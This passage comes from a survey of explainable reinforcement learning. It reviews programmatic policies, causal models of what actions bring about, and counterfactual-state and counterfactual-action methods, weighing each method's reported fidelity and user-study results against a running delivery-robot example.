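A version that placed its points at random earned similar returns on the first three tasks but needed roughly two to three times as many regions, so using the value network mainly reduces the number of regions. The value network is also a rougher guide than VIPER's weights, because a low value may only mean that the situation is bad whatever the agent does. With more than a few regions, the policy is hard to read because a person has to compare distances to many points before applying a formula, and the walker's formulas use 24 inputs.

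### Policies written as programs

Unlike a decision tree, a program can include a loop such as "repeat this until you reach the wall". A researcher can limit what programs may contain by defining a *domain-specific language*, a small programming language for one kind of task. The language specifies what a program can observe, which actions it can take, and how it can combine them with conditions and loops.

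Good programs are hard to find because changing one word can completely change what a program does. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Verma and colleagues trained a neural network, then searched for a program that imitates it. The network guides the search, much as it does in VIPER. In *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021), Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues object that these programs must follow templates that someone has to design for each task.

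LEAPS uses 50,000 randomly generated programs to train one network that encodes programs as points in a continuous space and another that decodes the points back into programs. The training also encourages the encoder to place programs that behave alike close together. To solve a task, LEAPS samples points from this space, decodes them into programs, runs the programs, and moves its sampling towards the points whose programs earned the highest rewards. It doesn't learn the task from a neural policy, so the resulting program doesn't describe an existing agent.

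Trivedi and colleagues tested LEAPS on six tasks in Karel, a grid world in which an agent moves around and picks up or puts down markers. In a stair-climbing task, LEAPS scored a perfect 1.00 and VIPER scored 0.02. They attribute the gap to LEAPS's ability to write loops, since the solution is to repeat one short movement. In a task that requires collecting a marker from every cell, LEAPS scored 0.45 and a neural policy scored 0.90. The program for that task is longer and more complicated than most of the random programs used in training.

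The programs for stair climbing and for a maze also worked perfectly on 100 × 100 grids, although LEAPS had found them on grids no larger than 12 × 12. VIPER's trees scored 0.00 and 0.10 on the large grids. In another test, non-experts read some of the weaker programs and tried to improve them. They raised the reward by an average of 97% with up to three edits and 125% with up to five. This is better evidence that the programs are understandable than a count of lines or leaves, because a person is unlikely to fix a program without understanding it.

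*Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) applies the idea to factory scheduling. Its system, ProRL, writes programs that choose among five rules of thumb common in industry, such as "do the shortest operation next". The programs' conditions use five measures of the factory's state, such as the share of machines that are free. ProRL doesn't need a neural teacher either. It randomly changes the program's structure and tunes the numbers in each new version with Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier results to choose which values to try next.

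In problems with 100 jobs and 20 machines, ProRL's schedules took 1.0% longer than the best known ones, compared with 8.3% for the best single rule of thumb and 7.1% for a neural network that chose among the same rules. Neural methods that construct or improve whole schedules did better than ProRL on many of the smaller problems. ProRL trained on each problem separately, so the results don't show that one program would work across many problems.

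One of its programs starts with this condition:

$$1.00 + 0.79\,LD - 0.84\,AM + 1.20\,AO - 0.84\,JD - 1.84\,ST > 0$$

If the condition holds, the program picks the job with the most work remaining. When all five measures are 0.5, the left side is 0.235 and the condition holds, but it fails if $ST$ rises to 0.7. The program is short and explicit, but a factory operator would need a calculator to predict what it will do. Hu and colleagues themselves used a language model to put the program into words.

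### What the features allow a tree to say

All these methods need inputs that people can understand. A tree trained on the robot's camera image would test whether particular pixels are brighter than some value, which wouldn't help anyone understand the robot's decisions. Someone has to supply features such as "sign", "wet floor" and "beside the stairwell", and the tree can only explain decisions in terms of those features.

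If the list contains "wet floor" but not "sign", the tree won't show the robot's shortcut. If it contains both, the algorithm has no basis for choosing between them. DAgger and VIPER would not help, because the tree never encounters a leak in the training environment either. A tree can be very informative when it is built from the right features and states, and one revealed a shortcut in an agent that played Pong.

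Feature names can also suggest more than the tree contains. Xiong and colleagues present an eight-leaf tree for a tiger hunting an antelope on a grid, and describe parts of it as a "cornering strategy" and "escape prevention". The tree only compares the animals' coordinates with fixed numbers. The descriptions may help people remember the rules, but they are the researchers' interpretation.

Most studies measure readability by the number of leaves or the depth of the tree. Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that a larger tree with clear features may be easier to read than a smaller one with obscure features, and that only studies with people could show whether it is.

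### Running the readable policy instead

If a tree performs as well as the network, the obvious step is to replace the network with the tree. This applies Rudin's argument for readable models to an agent. Someone who finds a bad rule in the tree can change it, and a proof about the tree applies to the system in use, as long as the proof's assumptions about the environment hold.

The argument is strong for cart-pole, small planning problems and perhaps factory scheduling. It is weaker for walking robots, where the readable versions lose a large share of the return, and for agents that act on images. A tree that branches on whether there is a sign needs a sign detector, which in practice would usually be another neural network. A manager could then read how the robot chooses its route, but would still have to trust the detector. Trivedi and colleagues also note that their programs would need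 separate perception modules on real robots.

If the network stays in use, the tree is only a hypothesis about how the network works, but it can still be useful. For example, a tree that branches on the question "Is there a sign?" gives a mechanistic analyst something specific to look for in the robot's network and to test by intervention.

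## Building a causal model of what actions bring about

A decision tree shows which action the agent takes in each state, but not what the action is for. Someone who asks why the delivery robot took the long way may want to hear that this route avoids spills and that a spill would have prevented the delivery. Answering this way requires a model of how actions change the world, which several XRL methods build and use to explain the agent. These explanations may show only that the action was a good idea, not why the agent chose it.

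### Structural causal models

A *structural causal model* is a set of variables, with a rule for how each one gets its value. For the robot at the fork, the rules are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Sign} &:= \text{Wet} \\
\text{Route} &:= \text{long if Sign, otherwise short} \\
\text{Spill} &:= f(\text{Route}, \text{Wet}, \text{luck}) \\
\text{Delivery} &:= \text{not Spill}
\end{aligned}
$$

Under $f$, the long way never leads to a spill. The short way leads to one with probability 0.1 if the floor is dry and 0.5 if it is wet. Wetness and luck are *exogenous* because they come from outside the model. The other four variables are *endogenous* because the rules determine them. The *causal graph* has an arrow from each variable to the ones it helps determine.

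The rules work in one direction, which is why they use := instead of an equals sign. An intervention replaces one rule and leaves the rest alone. If someone takes the sign away on a wet day, the first rule becomes "Sign := no", and the robot takes the short way and spills its load half the time. Merely seeing no sign is different, because in training that meant the floor was dry.

The second rule is the robot's policy. The other three describe the building and its staff, and would stay the same if a different robot took over. This difference matters because the best-known causal method in XRL has no rule for how the agent chooses actions.

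### Action influence models

Madumal and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, call their causal model an *action influence model*. Their main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II with four actions: build a supply depot, build barracks, train marines and attack.

The researchers draw the causal graph by hand and label each arrow with an action. For instance, the numbers of depots and barracks affect the size of the army only when the agent trains marines. The arrows eventually lead to the rewards for destroying enemy units and buildings.

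The equations are learned from the agent's recorded experience. Each variable has a separate equation for each action that affects it, so a record of the agent building a depot updates only the equations for that action. Linear regression was accurate enough in most of the tests.

To answer "why?", the method follows the arrows from the action to the rewards. If the chain is long, it keeps only the first and last links. To answer "why not?", it works out the conditions under which the other action would have been better and reports how they differ from the actual state.

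In one example, the agent builds a supply depot and a user asks why it didn't build barracks. The agent has 12 workers, 1 depot, 2 barracks and 22 army units, and has destroyed 10 enemy units and 7 buildings.

1. The chain for the chosen action runs from depots to army units to destroyed units and buildings.
2. The chain for the alternative runs from barracks to army units to the same rewards.
3. According to the model, building barracks would be the better choice in a state that is identical except for having 3 depots.
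4. The only difference is 1 depot instead of 3, so the answer is that the agent wants more depots, in order to destroy more units and buildings.

The explanation shown to users leaves out both numbers, although "it has one depot and needs three" would be more useful. The three is the model's estimate, which could be tested by giving the agent three depots and seeing whether it builds barracks, but the paper does not report such a test.

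Madumal and colleagues tested whether the equations could predict the agent's next action, assuming the agent picks the action with the largest effect. The best versions were right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II and 86.0% in cart-pole, but only 56.9% for a two-legged walker, whose continuous actions the method can't handle properly.

### The study with 120 people

The researchers then tested the explanations on 120 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, with 30 in each of four groups. One group saw only video of the agent. Another also saw "relevant variable" explanations, which name a variable that the action is likely to increase. The other two saw causal explanations, one group in the simple form above and the other with the agent's smaller individual actions added to the graph.

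Participants watched five clips, and all but the video-only group could ask "why?" and "why not?" questions. They then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. A correct answer earned 2 points and "I don't know" earned 1, for a maximum of 16.

| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| Causal, simple | 10.90 |
| Causal, detailed | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
| Video only | 8.53 |

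Someone who always answered "I don't know" would score 8, so the video alone helped very little. The group given simple causal explanations scored significantly higher than the video group ($p$ = 0.006) and the relevant-variables group ($p$ = 0.034). The group given detailed causal explanations did not score significantly higher than either ($p$ = 0.097 and 0.316), and the two causal groups did not differ significantly from each other. Scores were slightly lower on tasks that required participants to combine chains they had seen separately.

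On five-point scales, people rated the simple causal explanations higher than the relevant variables for completeness (by 0.87), sufficient detail (1.01) and satisfaction (0.74). The 0.40 difference in how well people felt they understood the agent was not significant. Only the rating for sufficient detail was significantly higher than with video alone. None of the four measures of trust differed significantly. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust requires more interaction, or that their agent wasn't a trustworthy player.

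The scores are good evidence that the explanations help people predict this agent, but weaker evidence that the explanations are faithful. Participants learned how the game works, for example that marines need barracks, and anyone who knows this can guess what a sensible player will do next. Self-rated StarCraft experience did not predict the scores, which is somewhat at odds with the idea that game knowledge explains them, but few participants had much experience and the game differed from the standard one.

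### What an action makes possible later

The same researchers next studied how people themselves explain agents. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 30 people watched StarCraft II agents and wrote 240 explanations, eight each. They most often mentioned the agent's actions and features of the game, followed by time, usually as something the agent would do later. One person wrote that the AI would want barracks so that it could then train soldiers.

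Psychologists call this an *opportunity chain*, in which A enables B and B causes C. The later action, B, is the *distal* action. A distal explanation of why the agent is training a marine would add that this enables an attack, which will destroy enemy units. The method predicts the distal action with a recurrent network trained on the agent's recorded behaviour.

It also adds a small decision tree that imitates the policy. The researchers added the tree because, as they acknowledge, their earlier equations model the environment and therefore explain why an action would be a good idea rather than why the agent chose it. The tree predicted the agent's actions better than the equations did in all six test tasks, with 97.4% accuracy in StarCraft II and 96.8% in cart-pole.

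However, the method then removes any variable from the tree's reasons that isn't on the causal chain from the action to the rewards, on the assumption that it is irrelevant. For the delivery robot, a tree could correctly split on the sign. But the sign isn't on the chain from the robot's route to a spill to a failed delivery, so the method would delete the true reason for the robot's choice. The method is especially likely to remove shortcuts, because the agent relies on them even though they don't affect the outcome.

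In a second study, 90 people each saw all three types of explanation, in three different scenarios. These are the shares of correct answers:

| Scenario | Video only | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 38% | 50–53% | 60% |
| Rescuing a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building with a human partner | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Distal explanations were significantly better than video in every scenario, but significantly better than causal explanations only in the building task. The question in that task was what the participant should do next, so an explanation that names a coming action might nearly give away the answer. The quality ratings followed a similar pattern. Causal explanations had clearly beaten video in the first study, but here they did so only when the agent fought an enemy, and even that result was just short of significance in one of the two statistical tests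 ($p$ = 0.056).

### Learning the graph from data

Drawing a graph by hand becomes impractical in larger tasks, and a person may draw it wrongly. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) learn the graph from recorded transitions instead. They draw an arrow from a current variable to a next-step variable only if the current variable still helps predict the next-step one when all the other current variables are known. In a test environment with deliberately misleading correlations, the method recovered 99.3% of the true dependencies.

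This rule would fail on the delivery robot's training data. Once either the sign or the floor is known, the other adds no information about spills. The method would therefore draw no arrow from either one to spills, which would seem to depend only on the route. It could find the arrow from the floor only if the data included something like a leak.

A learned graph also depends on what the agent did. In a StarCraft II task about producing marines, the method found that barracks require depots and that marines come from barracks, but it found no link from workers to money, although workers collect the minerals that pay for everything. Yu and colleagues conclude that the agent had not built workers often enough to reveal the link.

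They draw a less convincing conclusion about a lunar lander. The graph contained no cause for the craft coming to rest, which they take to show that resting is not an important consideration in the agent's policy. But they fitted this graph after training, to data that they say contained too few chances to discover what makes the craft rest. The cause is missing because of the limited data, and the policy could still depend heavily on getting the craft to rest.

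In the marine task, Yu and colleagues trained the agent on experience simulated by the causal model, which they argue makes the explanations more faithful. This does tie the agent's behaviour more closely to the model. For example, if the model has no link from workers to money, an agent trained on it has less reason to build workers. But the agent still chooses its actions with a separate policy network, which may have learned what to do in each state without learning the causal graph.

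In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) intervene on a trained agent instead of relying only on records. They add small random changes to its actions, observe how the return changes, and fit a simple model in which one summary variable $Z$ causes the return. They test this model for *interventional consistency*, which means that changing the actions and then summarizing the episode should give the same distribution of results as summarizing first and then making the corresponding change to $Z$.

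The method showed that an agent that swings a pendulum upright did better when swinging clockwise than anticlockwise. The task is symmetric, so this bias must come from the policy. A second agent kept letting the pendulum tip over at the top, and the causal model correctly identified the direction of torque that would prevent this. These findings help explain why an agent succeeds or fails, but not how its network picks an action.

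### CausalXRL

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) presents a method for explaining strategies in games where each player controls many units. Its main example is MicroRTS, a small strategy game made for research. Experts first choose readable features, such as the number of enemy barracks. For each pair of features, a statistical model then estimates how much a change in the first would affect the next change in the second, with the remaining features held fixed. The method draws an arrow from the first feature to the second if the 95% interval for this effect excludes zero.

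Unlike Kekić and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues learn the arrows without intervening, so they must assume that the chosen features include everything that could distort the estimates. The arrows also mix the rules of the game with the agent's habits. For example, more barracks lead to more ranged units partly because of the rules and partly because the agent chooses to build those units when it could use its barracks to build something else.

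To measure fidelity, the researchers predicted the agent's action from the features with arrows into it:

| Task | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| Lunar lander | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| Pong with two players | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| MicroRTS (reduced version) | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% |

CausalXRL did better than an ordinary decision tree in three of the four tasks, and building its graph took half a second or less. But its predictions come from Bayesian additive regression trees, which add up many small trees and are usually more accurate than a single one. The predictions also use some features that the graph does not list as causes. Without a comparison to the same kind of model but no graph, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the causal structure. The test also covered only states in which the graph had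 at least one arrow into the action.

The user study had eight participants, recruited through a mailing list for graduate students, each with more than seven years of experience with strategy games. With the causal graphs, they answered 8 of 8 prediction questions correctly. Without them, they answered 4 of 8 correctly, although they could look at earlier states and at scores for each feature's importance. Even if all 16 answers were independent, the difference would not quite be significant ($p$ ≈ 0.08). Zhang and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and not designed for statistical comparisons. On average, participants rated the graphs of individual game states between 4.0 and 4.75 out of 5 for both explanation quality and trust, but they did not rate another method for comparison.

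One expert was confused by a loop in which heavy and ranged units each reduce the other, until the experimenter explained that it represented a production trade-off. Both arrows of this loop disappeared from the overall graph when the researchers raised the threshold from 95% to 99% in a sensitivity analysis.

### Causes in the environment and causes in the network

Zhang and colleagues state that their graphs are surrogates for the agent's behaviour and do not recover its internal reasoning. Other work is less careful about this distinction. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, presents a causal model of the environment's dynamics as a way to understand why an agent acts. It reports that its explanations vary 82% less than random ones, but this stability does not show that they are correct.

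In a correct causal graph of the delivery robot's building, the wet floor causes spills, and the sign affects them only through the robot's choice of route. An explanation based on this graph would cite the wet floor, the same wrong reason that a decision tree can give. A more accurate model of the building would not help, since it would only make it more certain that the sign has no direct effect on spills.

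There is a serious argument that capable agents must nevertheless learn such causes. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent able to solve a decision task robustly, across a large enough range of changes to its environment, must have learned a causal model of that environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) adds the qualification that an agent optimal only for immediate outcomes need not learn how its actions change the state. The theorem about robust agents doesn't apply to the delivery robot, which fails as soon as a pipe leaks. Agents that rely on shortcuts most need explaining, but the theorem gives the least reassurance that they have learned a causal model. Even when an agent must have learned one, it need not match the researcher's graph.

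Researchers can show that a graph describes the agent's own reasoning only by testing the agent. Suppose the claim is that the robot takes the long way because it sees water and expects a spill. The robot also takes the long way when the floor is dry but a sign has been left standing, so the claim is false.

A different robot that did respond to water would pass this test. It still might not predict spills, because its network could link seeing water directly to taking the long way. A researcher could train a probe to read the likelihood of a spill from the network's activations, but the network might not use that information. The researcher could get stronger evidence by lowering the network's internal estimate of a spill while the water stays in view. If the graph is right, the robot should then take the short way. This test applies interventional consistency to the network instead of the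 environment. Kekić and colleagues point to work by Geiger and others on language models that uses a known causal graph to constrain a network in a similar way.

A causal claim about activations therefore describes the robot's network rather than its environment, and either can change without the other. If the building's owner laid a non-slip floor, water would no longer cause spills, and the arrow between them would disappear from the graph of the building. The robot's network would not change, so the robot would still take the long way whenever it saw a sign.

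## Generating counterfactual states and alternative actions

On a dry floor with no sign in view, the delivery robot takes the short way. An operator could ask what would have to be different for it to take the long way, and find out by changing the state until the action changes. The operator could also ask what would have happened if the robot had taken the long way, which requires changing the action and following the consequences.

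People easily confuse these questions. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) introduce the subject with a walking robot that turns left because going straight would have made it fall into a hole. This example explains the action by its consequences, but the methods in their software look for changed states in which the agent would act differently.

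The robot's Q-values imply that it should stop taking the short way when the spill risk $p$ exceeds 4/30, or about 13.3%. But its network receives a camera image, not $p$, so this threshold doesn't predict when the robot changes its route. It still takes the short way when a pipe leaks, and adding the sign makes it switch routes even on a dry floor where the risk is still 10%.

### Drawing the changed image

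*Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2019) introduced the *counterfactual state*, a minimally changed version of a state $s$ in which the agent chooses action $a'$ instead of $a$. Olson, Khanna and colleagues developed the method further in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021). In one of their Space Invaders examples, the agent moves left and shoots, but it would move right if one particular enemy were missing.

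The obvious approach is to edit pixels until the action changes. However, a network's output can change after edits too small for a person to see, and such edits explain nothing to a viewer. When Olson and colleagues tried an existing method that works on pixels, it returned either the original image or one covered in "snow". They therefore trained additional networks to draw the new image:

1. Split the agent's network in two. The first part turns the image into 256 numbers, and the last layer turns these into action probabilities.
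2. Train an encoder to compress the image into 16 numbers, and a discriminator to predict the agent's action probabilities from them. Penalize the encoder if the discriminator succeeds, so that the 16 numbers contain little of what determines the action.
3. Train a generator to rebuild the image from the 16 numbers and the action probabilities. It has to get the missing information from the probabilities.
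4. Starting from the agent's 256 numbers for the current image, search for nearby values that make $a'$ more likely.
5. Give the generator the new action probabilities and the original 16 numbers.

The search in step 4 minimizes

$$\|z - E_w(A(s))\|^2 + \log\bigl(1 - \pi(D_w(z), a')\bigr).$$

Here $A(s)$ is the agent's 256 activations, and $\pi$ is its last layer. $E_w$ compresses these activations further and $D_w$ expands them again, which keeps the search close to activations the agent actually produces. The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls as $a'$ becomes more likely. However, the procedure does not ensure that the agent chooses $a'$ when given the finished image.

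To test whether counterfactual states help people, Olson and colleagues trained a Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship. It scored about as well as a normal agent, and people could not pick it out by watching it play. Non-experts identified it more effectively with counterfactual states than with no explanation or with the most similar recorded frame in which the agent had taken the other action.

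Olson and colleagues set the penalty in step 2 to 100 for the flawed agent, compared with 50 for most of their agents, to make the changes easier to see. This weakens the result, because participants may have noticed a difference between the generators as well as between the agents.

### Translating from one action to another

Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, treat the task as image translation. Existing networks can turn a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra and leave the background alone. In GANterfactual-RL, all the states in which the agent goes left form one category, all those in which it goes right form another, and a generator learns to translate between categories. Its training rewards it for three things:

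- The new image looks like a real frame from the game.
- A second network, which has learned to predict the agent's actions, assigns the new image to $a'$.
- Translating the image to $a'$ and back to $a$ recovers the original, which discourages unnecessary changes.

The method needs only recorded states and actions. Huber and colleagues removed duplicates and random exploratory actions from the recordings and balanced the number of examples per action. When they skipped this preparation for one Pac-Man agent, the share of successful counterfactuals fell from 59% to 45%.

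*Validity* is the share of new images for which the agent chooses $a'$. *Proximity* is 1 minus the average change in the pixels' colour values, so a proximity of 1 means no change.

| Agent | Validity, Huber and colleagues | Validity, Olson and colleagues | Proximity, Huber and colleagues | Proximity, Olson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, standard reward | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.997 | 0.992 |
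| Pac-Man, rewarded for power pills | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| Pac-Man, rewarded for survival | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.995 | 0.992 |
| Space Invaders, normal | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Space Invaders, flawed | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.998 | 0.995 |

The agents had five or six actions, so most of the older method's validity scores are about what they would be if the agent picked actions at random. GANterfactual-RL does much better, but the agent still doesn't choose the intended action for 30% to 54% of its images. Some of these failures may come from the test itself. The agents normally receive four consecutive frames, which show how things are moving, but Huber and colleagues gave them four copies of one generated frame. The proximity scores are all close to 1, presumably because most of each image is unchanged background, so they don't distinguish the methods well.

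In a user study, 81 people looked at the three Pac-Man agents and tried to identify the objects, such as ghosts or power pills, that mattered most to each agent's strategy. Participants averaged 0.80 out of 3 points without counterfactuals, 1.18 with counterfactuals from the older method and 1.65 with those from GANterfactual-RL. The GANterfactual-RL group scored significantly higher than the other two groups ($p$ = 0.001 and 0.038).

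The groups were not quite comparable, though. Huber and colleagues excluded seven of the 30 people recruited for the GANterfactual-RL group, but nobody from the group without counterfactuals. One reason for exclusion was never looking at a counterfactual, which could apply only to people who were given them. This may have removed a larger share of careless participants from the groups with counterfactuals.

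Counterfactuals did not significantly help people choose which agent would score more or survive longer. People who saw the older method's images were significantly less satisfied than people who saw none. Some participants in both counterfactual groups complained about visual artifacts.

### Counterfactuals that an agent could reach

Counterfactual explanations became popular for classifiers. If a bank's model refuses a loan, the explanation shows the applicant what to change. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) argues that the definition needs revising for agents because they act in sequence and pursue goals. Two states can look almost identical and be many actions apart. A different goal can also change the agent's action in the same state. For instance, the second delivery robot, which has a −40 penalty for damage, takes the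 long way in the same state in which the first takes the short way.

Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, therefore search for a sequence of actions $A$ that leads from the current state $x$ to a counterfactual state. They score each sequence on three criteria, with lower scores being better:

- *Reachability* is the number of actions in $A$.
- *Stochastic certainty* is $1 - P(\text{the agent chooses } a' \text{ after } A)$. It penalizes sequences that work only with luck.
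- *Fidelity* is $1 - \prod_{a \in A} \text{softmax}(Q)[a]$. It penalizes sequences that the agent itself would be unlikely to follow. (This has nothing to do with the fidelity of a surrogate.)

The softmax function turns Q-values into probabilities by giving each action a weight of $e^Q$. At the fork without a sign, the robot's values of 5 and 4 become 73% for the short way and 27% for the long way, although the robot always takes the short way. Multiplying every reward by 10 would not change the robot's behavior, but it would reduce the long way's probability to below 0.01%. The fidelity score therefore partly measures the size of the rewards. It also worsens with every added action, so a long sequence counts against a counterfactual twice.

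RACCER searches by building a tree of possible futures. In each round it follows a promising branch, or occasionally a less explored one, to its end, tries every action there and scores the resulting states. After 300 rounds it keeps only the states in which the agent would choose $a'$ and returns the one with the lowest combined score. The search requires a simulator and the agent's Q-values, but not its weights.

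Gajcin and Dusparic tested RACCER on a small grid where an agent shoots a dragon and trees can grow back in its path. All of RACCER's counterfactuals were valid and realistic, which its search guarantees. GANterfactual-RL produced counterfactuals that were valid in 58% of cases and realistic in 76%, though its designers built it for images rather than grids. RACCER found a counterfactual for only 75% of the queries. In about two-thirds of the failures, a well-trained agent would never have taken the requested action. In another grid task, RACCER found counterfactuals for 81% of the queries about a well-trained agent but only 43.5% of those about a poorly trained one. This is a drawback for developers, who most need explanations when an agent performs badly.

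In one study, 121 people learned about two agents from examples with counterfactuals, then predicted the agents' actions in new states. They were right 76.19% of the time with RACCER and 70.94% with GANterfactual-RL ($p$ = 0.0185). No group saw examples without counterfactuals, so the study doesn't show whether either method is better than examples alone. When participants had to choose the agent that would save costs or finish quickly, they were right 53% of the time with RACCER and 59% with GANterfactual-RL. This difference was not significant, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

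### Realistic images can hide the reason

Requiring counterfactuals to be realistic or reachable would not help much with the robot's shortcut. Suppose the operator asks for a counterfactual to the dry fork. The training images show either both a sign and a wet floor or neither, so a generator that has learned to imitate them would probably draw both. If waiting were one of the robot's actions, RACCER could reach the same scene by having the robot wait until the floor got wet and someone put up the sign. The robot would take the long way in that scene, so the counterfactual is valid, realistic and reachable, but it doesn't show whether the sign or the water changed the robot's route.

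To find out whether the robot responds to the water or the sign, researchers must erase each one separately from the image and give the network both versions. They test saliency maps with similar edits. The generator would be unlikely to produce an image of a sign on a dry floor, but that image is needed to identify the robot's cue.

A generator can also add patterns of its own, and a viewer can't distinguish these from the agent's reasons. The same problem appears when states are lists of numbers. Gajcin and colleagues collected GANterfactual-RL, RACCER and two faster variants in a software library called EARL and tested them on a simulated bike-sharing system. RACCER-Advance looks for future actions that would lead to a different decision, while RACCER-Rewind goes back several steps to look for different past actions.

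| Method | Time per counterfactual | Plausible | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | under 1 millisecond, after more than 13 hours of training | 82% | 69% |
| RACCER | 191 seconds | 100% | 31% |
| RACCER-Advance | 35 seconds | 100% | 57% |
| RACCER-Rewind | 71 seconds | 100% | 59% |

"Plausible" means only that a state obeys three rules, one of which is that no station holds more bikes than it has room for. Each state has 38 features, and even RACCER changed about 12 of them on average, so an operator would not know which of the 12 mattered. The test also accepted any change in the action. The agent chooses two stations and how many bikes to move between them, so moving six bikes instead of seven would count as a different action. Gajcin and colleagues did not test whether people find these explanations useful.

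There may be several correct counterfactuals, even for a perfect search. Imagine another delivery robot that takes the long way if it sees a sign or water. At a fork with neither, adding either one changes its route. An operator who saw only one of these counterfactuals would conclude that the robot responds to that feature and would miss the other. At a fork with both, removing only one does not change the route. Every method in the bike-sharing test produced one counterfactual per query, which would show an operator at most half of this robot's rule.

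### What another action would have led to

COViz, introduced in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023), shows what would have happened if an agent had chosen a different action. At a chosen state, the simulator makes the agent take its second-best action, then lets it follow its own policy for a few more steps. The viewer sees this alternative on the same screen as the agent's actual behavior. The method adapts DISAGREEMENTS, which compares two agents, to compare a single agent's behavior with its own alternatives.

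A simulation can reveal mistakes in the agent's estimates. When the pipe leaks, the robot's reward bars still show a small risk of damage, but if the simulator models the wet floor correctly, half of the simulated trips along the short way end in a spill. The simulation has to run more than once, because a single trip can mislead. On a dry floor, the short way earns 8 on nine trips out of ten, which looks much better than the long way's 4, but its average is only 5.

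A forced action may also make no lasting difference. When Amitai and colleagues selected states by the gap between Q-values, their simulated driver usually corrected the forced action at once, and the two videos looked almost the same. The researchers then selected states by the difference in value between the two end points instead. One forced action is enough at the robot's fork because the robot can't change its route afterwards, but in the middle of a corridor it would steer back.

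In Amitai and colleagues' first study, 115 people judged which of two rewards, such as speed or changing lanes, mattered more to a simulated driver. They were right 42% of the time with COViz, 45% with reward bars, 64% with both and 31% with neither. A second study, with 49 people, gave similar results for the three types of explanation. In both studies, the combination was significantly better than either explanation alone. This makes sense because the bars show the agent's expected rewards and the videos show what it then does. Amitai and colleagues describe COViz and reward bars as each better than random, which is hard to reconcile with the scores if each question had only two possible answers, since guessing would then give 50%. In the second study, 53% of participants ranked the combination last, even though people scored highest with it.

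"Second-best action" means little if actions are continuous, because the second-best insulin dose is nearly identical to the best. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, instead look for a sequence of actions that earns more reward than the recorded one and differs from it as little as possible. They measure the difference as

$$D = \sum_i \frac{|a_i - a'_i|}{|a_i| + \delta},$$

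where $a_i$ is the original action, $a'_i$ is the new one and $\delta$ is a positive number that prevents division by zero. The method trains a new policy on the task's reward minus a penalty proportional to $D$. In one example, a simulated patient's hour of treatment earned 12.8 for keeping blood glucose in range, and slightly different doses would have earned 13.7. A doctor can also fix the doses for certain glucose levels, and the method then changes only the others.

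In a lunar landing task, the method found a better sequence of actions for 81% of the test segments. Running the original policy again did so for 61%, so beating the recorded reward is fairly easy. The better sequences can help someone improve the agent, but they don't explain why it chose the original actions.

### Asking a world model both questions

Some agents learn a *world model*, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) uses one to predict the outcome of the action a user expected. It also trains a reverse world model on the same experience in reverse order. Given the predicted outcome and the expected action, the reverse model generates the state that should have come before. The user sees this state as an image, which represents the situation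 in which the agent would have done what they wanted.

In their study, 70 people watched agents fail to make coffee in a fictional game world, where recipes could require ingredients such as lava or milk from a cow. The researchers had moved, blocked or removed something in each scene, and participants had to identify the change. Those who saw the generated images were right 64.86% of the time, compared with 26.52% for those who saw only the recordings and about 6% for guessing. People with the images also reported more trust and less mental effort, and they took no longer.

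This is the largest benefit in any of these user studies, but the set-up was favourable. Singh and colleagues deliberately trained each agent in a single unchanging scene, so the generated images would mostly show that scene as it was before the change. Participants could look for the change by comparing the images with the recording. If an agent were trained in varied scenes, they would have no single layout to compare with. Singh and colleagues don't report feeding the generated states back to the agent to check that it would choose the expected action.

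The delivery robot with a leaking pipe is similar to the coffee-making agents, because something has changed that never changed in training. If the operator asks why the robot didn't take the long way, a reverse world model would probably generate the scene that usually precedes that action, a wet floor with a sign. The floor in front of the robot is already wet, so the only difference is the sign. At the dry fork, the same image would have been ambiguous, because both the water and the sign would differ. The leak separates these two cues, so which state the operator asks about can matter as much as the method.

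A valid counterfactual state establishes that the agent's own network chooses different actions for these two images, which a decision tree or a causal model of the building cannot do. It doesn't show how the network gets from the image to the action. But two images that differ only in the sign are a good starting point for finding out, because a researcher can run the network on both and see where its activations begin to differ.

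## Reverse-engineering the agent's network

When the delivery robot's network receives two images that differ only in the sign, its activations differ from the first layer on. Listing the activations that changed doesn't explain the robot's choice of route, because a researcher still has to work out what those activations represent, whether the choice depends on them, and how the network computes them.

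### Probe, intervene, trace

Most studies of agents' networks follow some or all of these steps:

1. *Hypothesis.* The researcher picks a concept that the network might represent, and defines it precisely enough to label every recorded state. For the robot, it might be "there is a sign in view".
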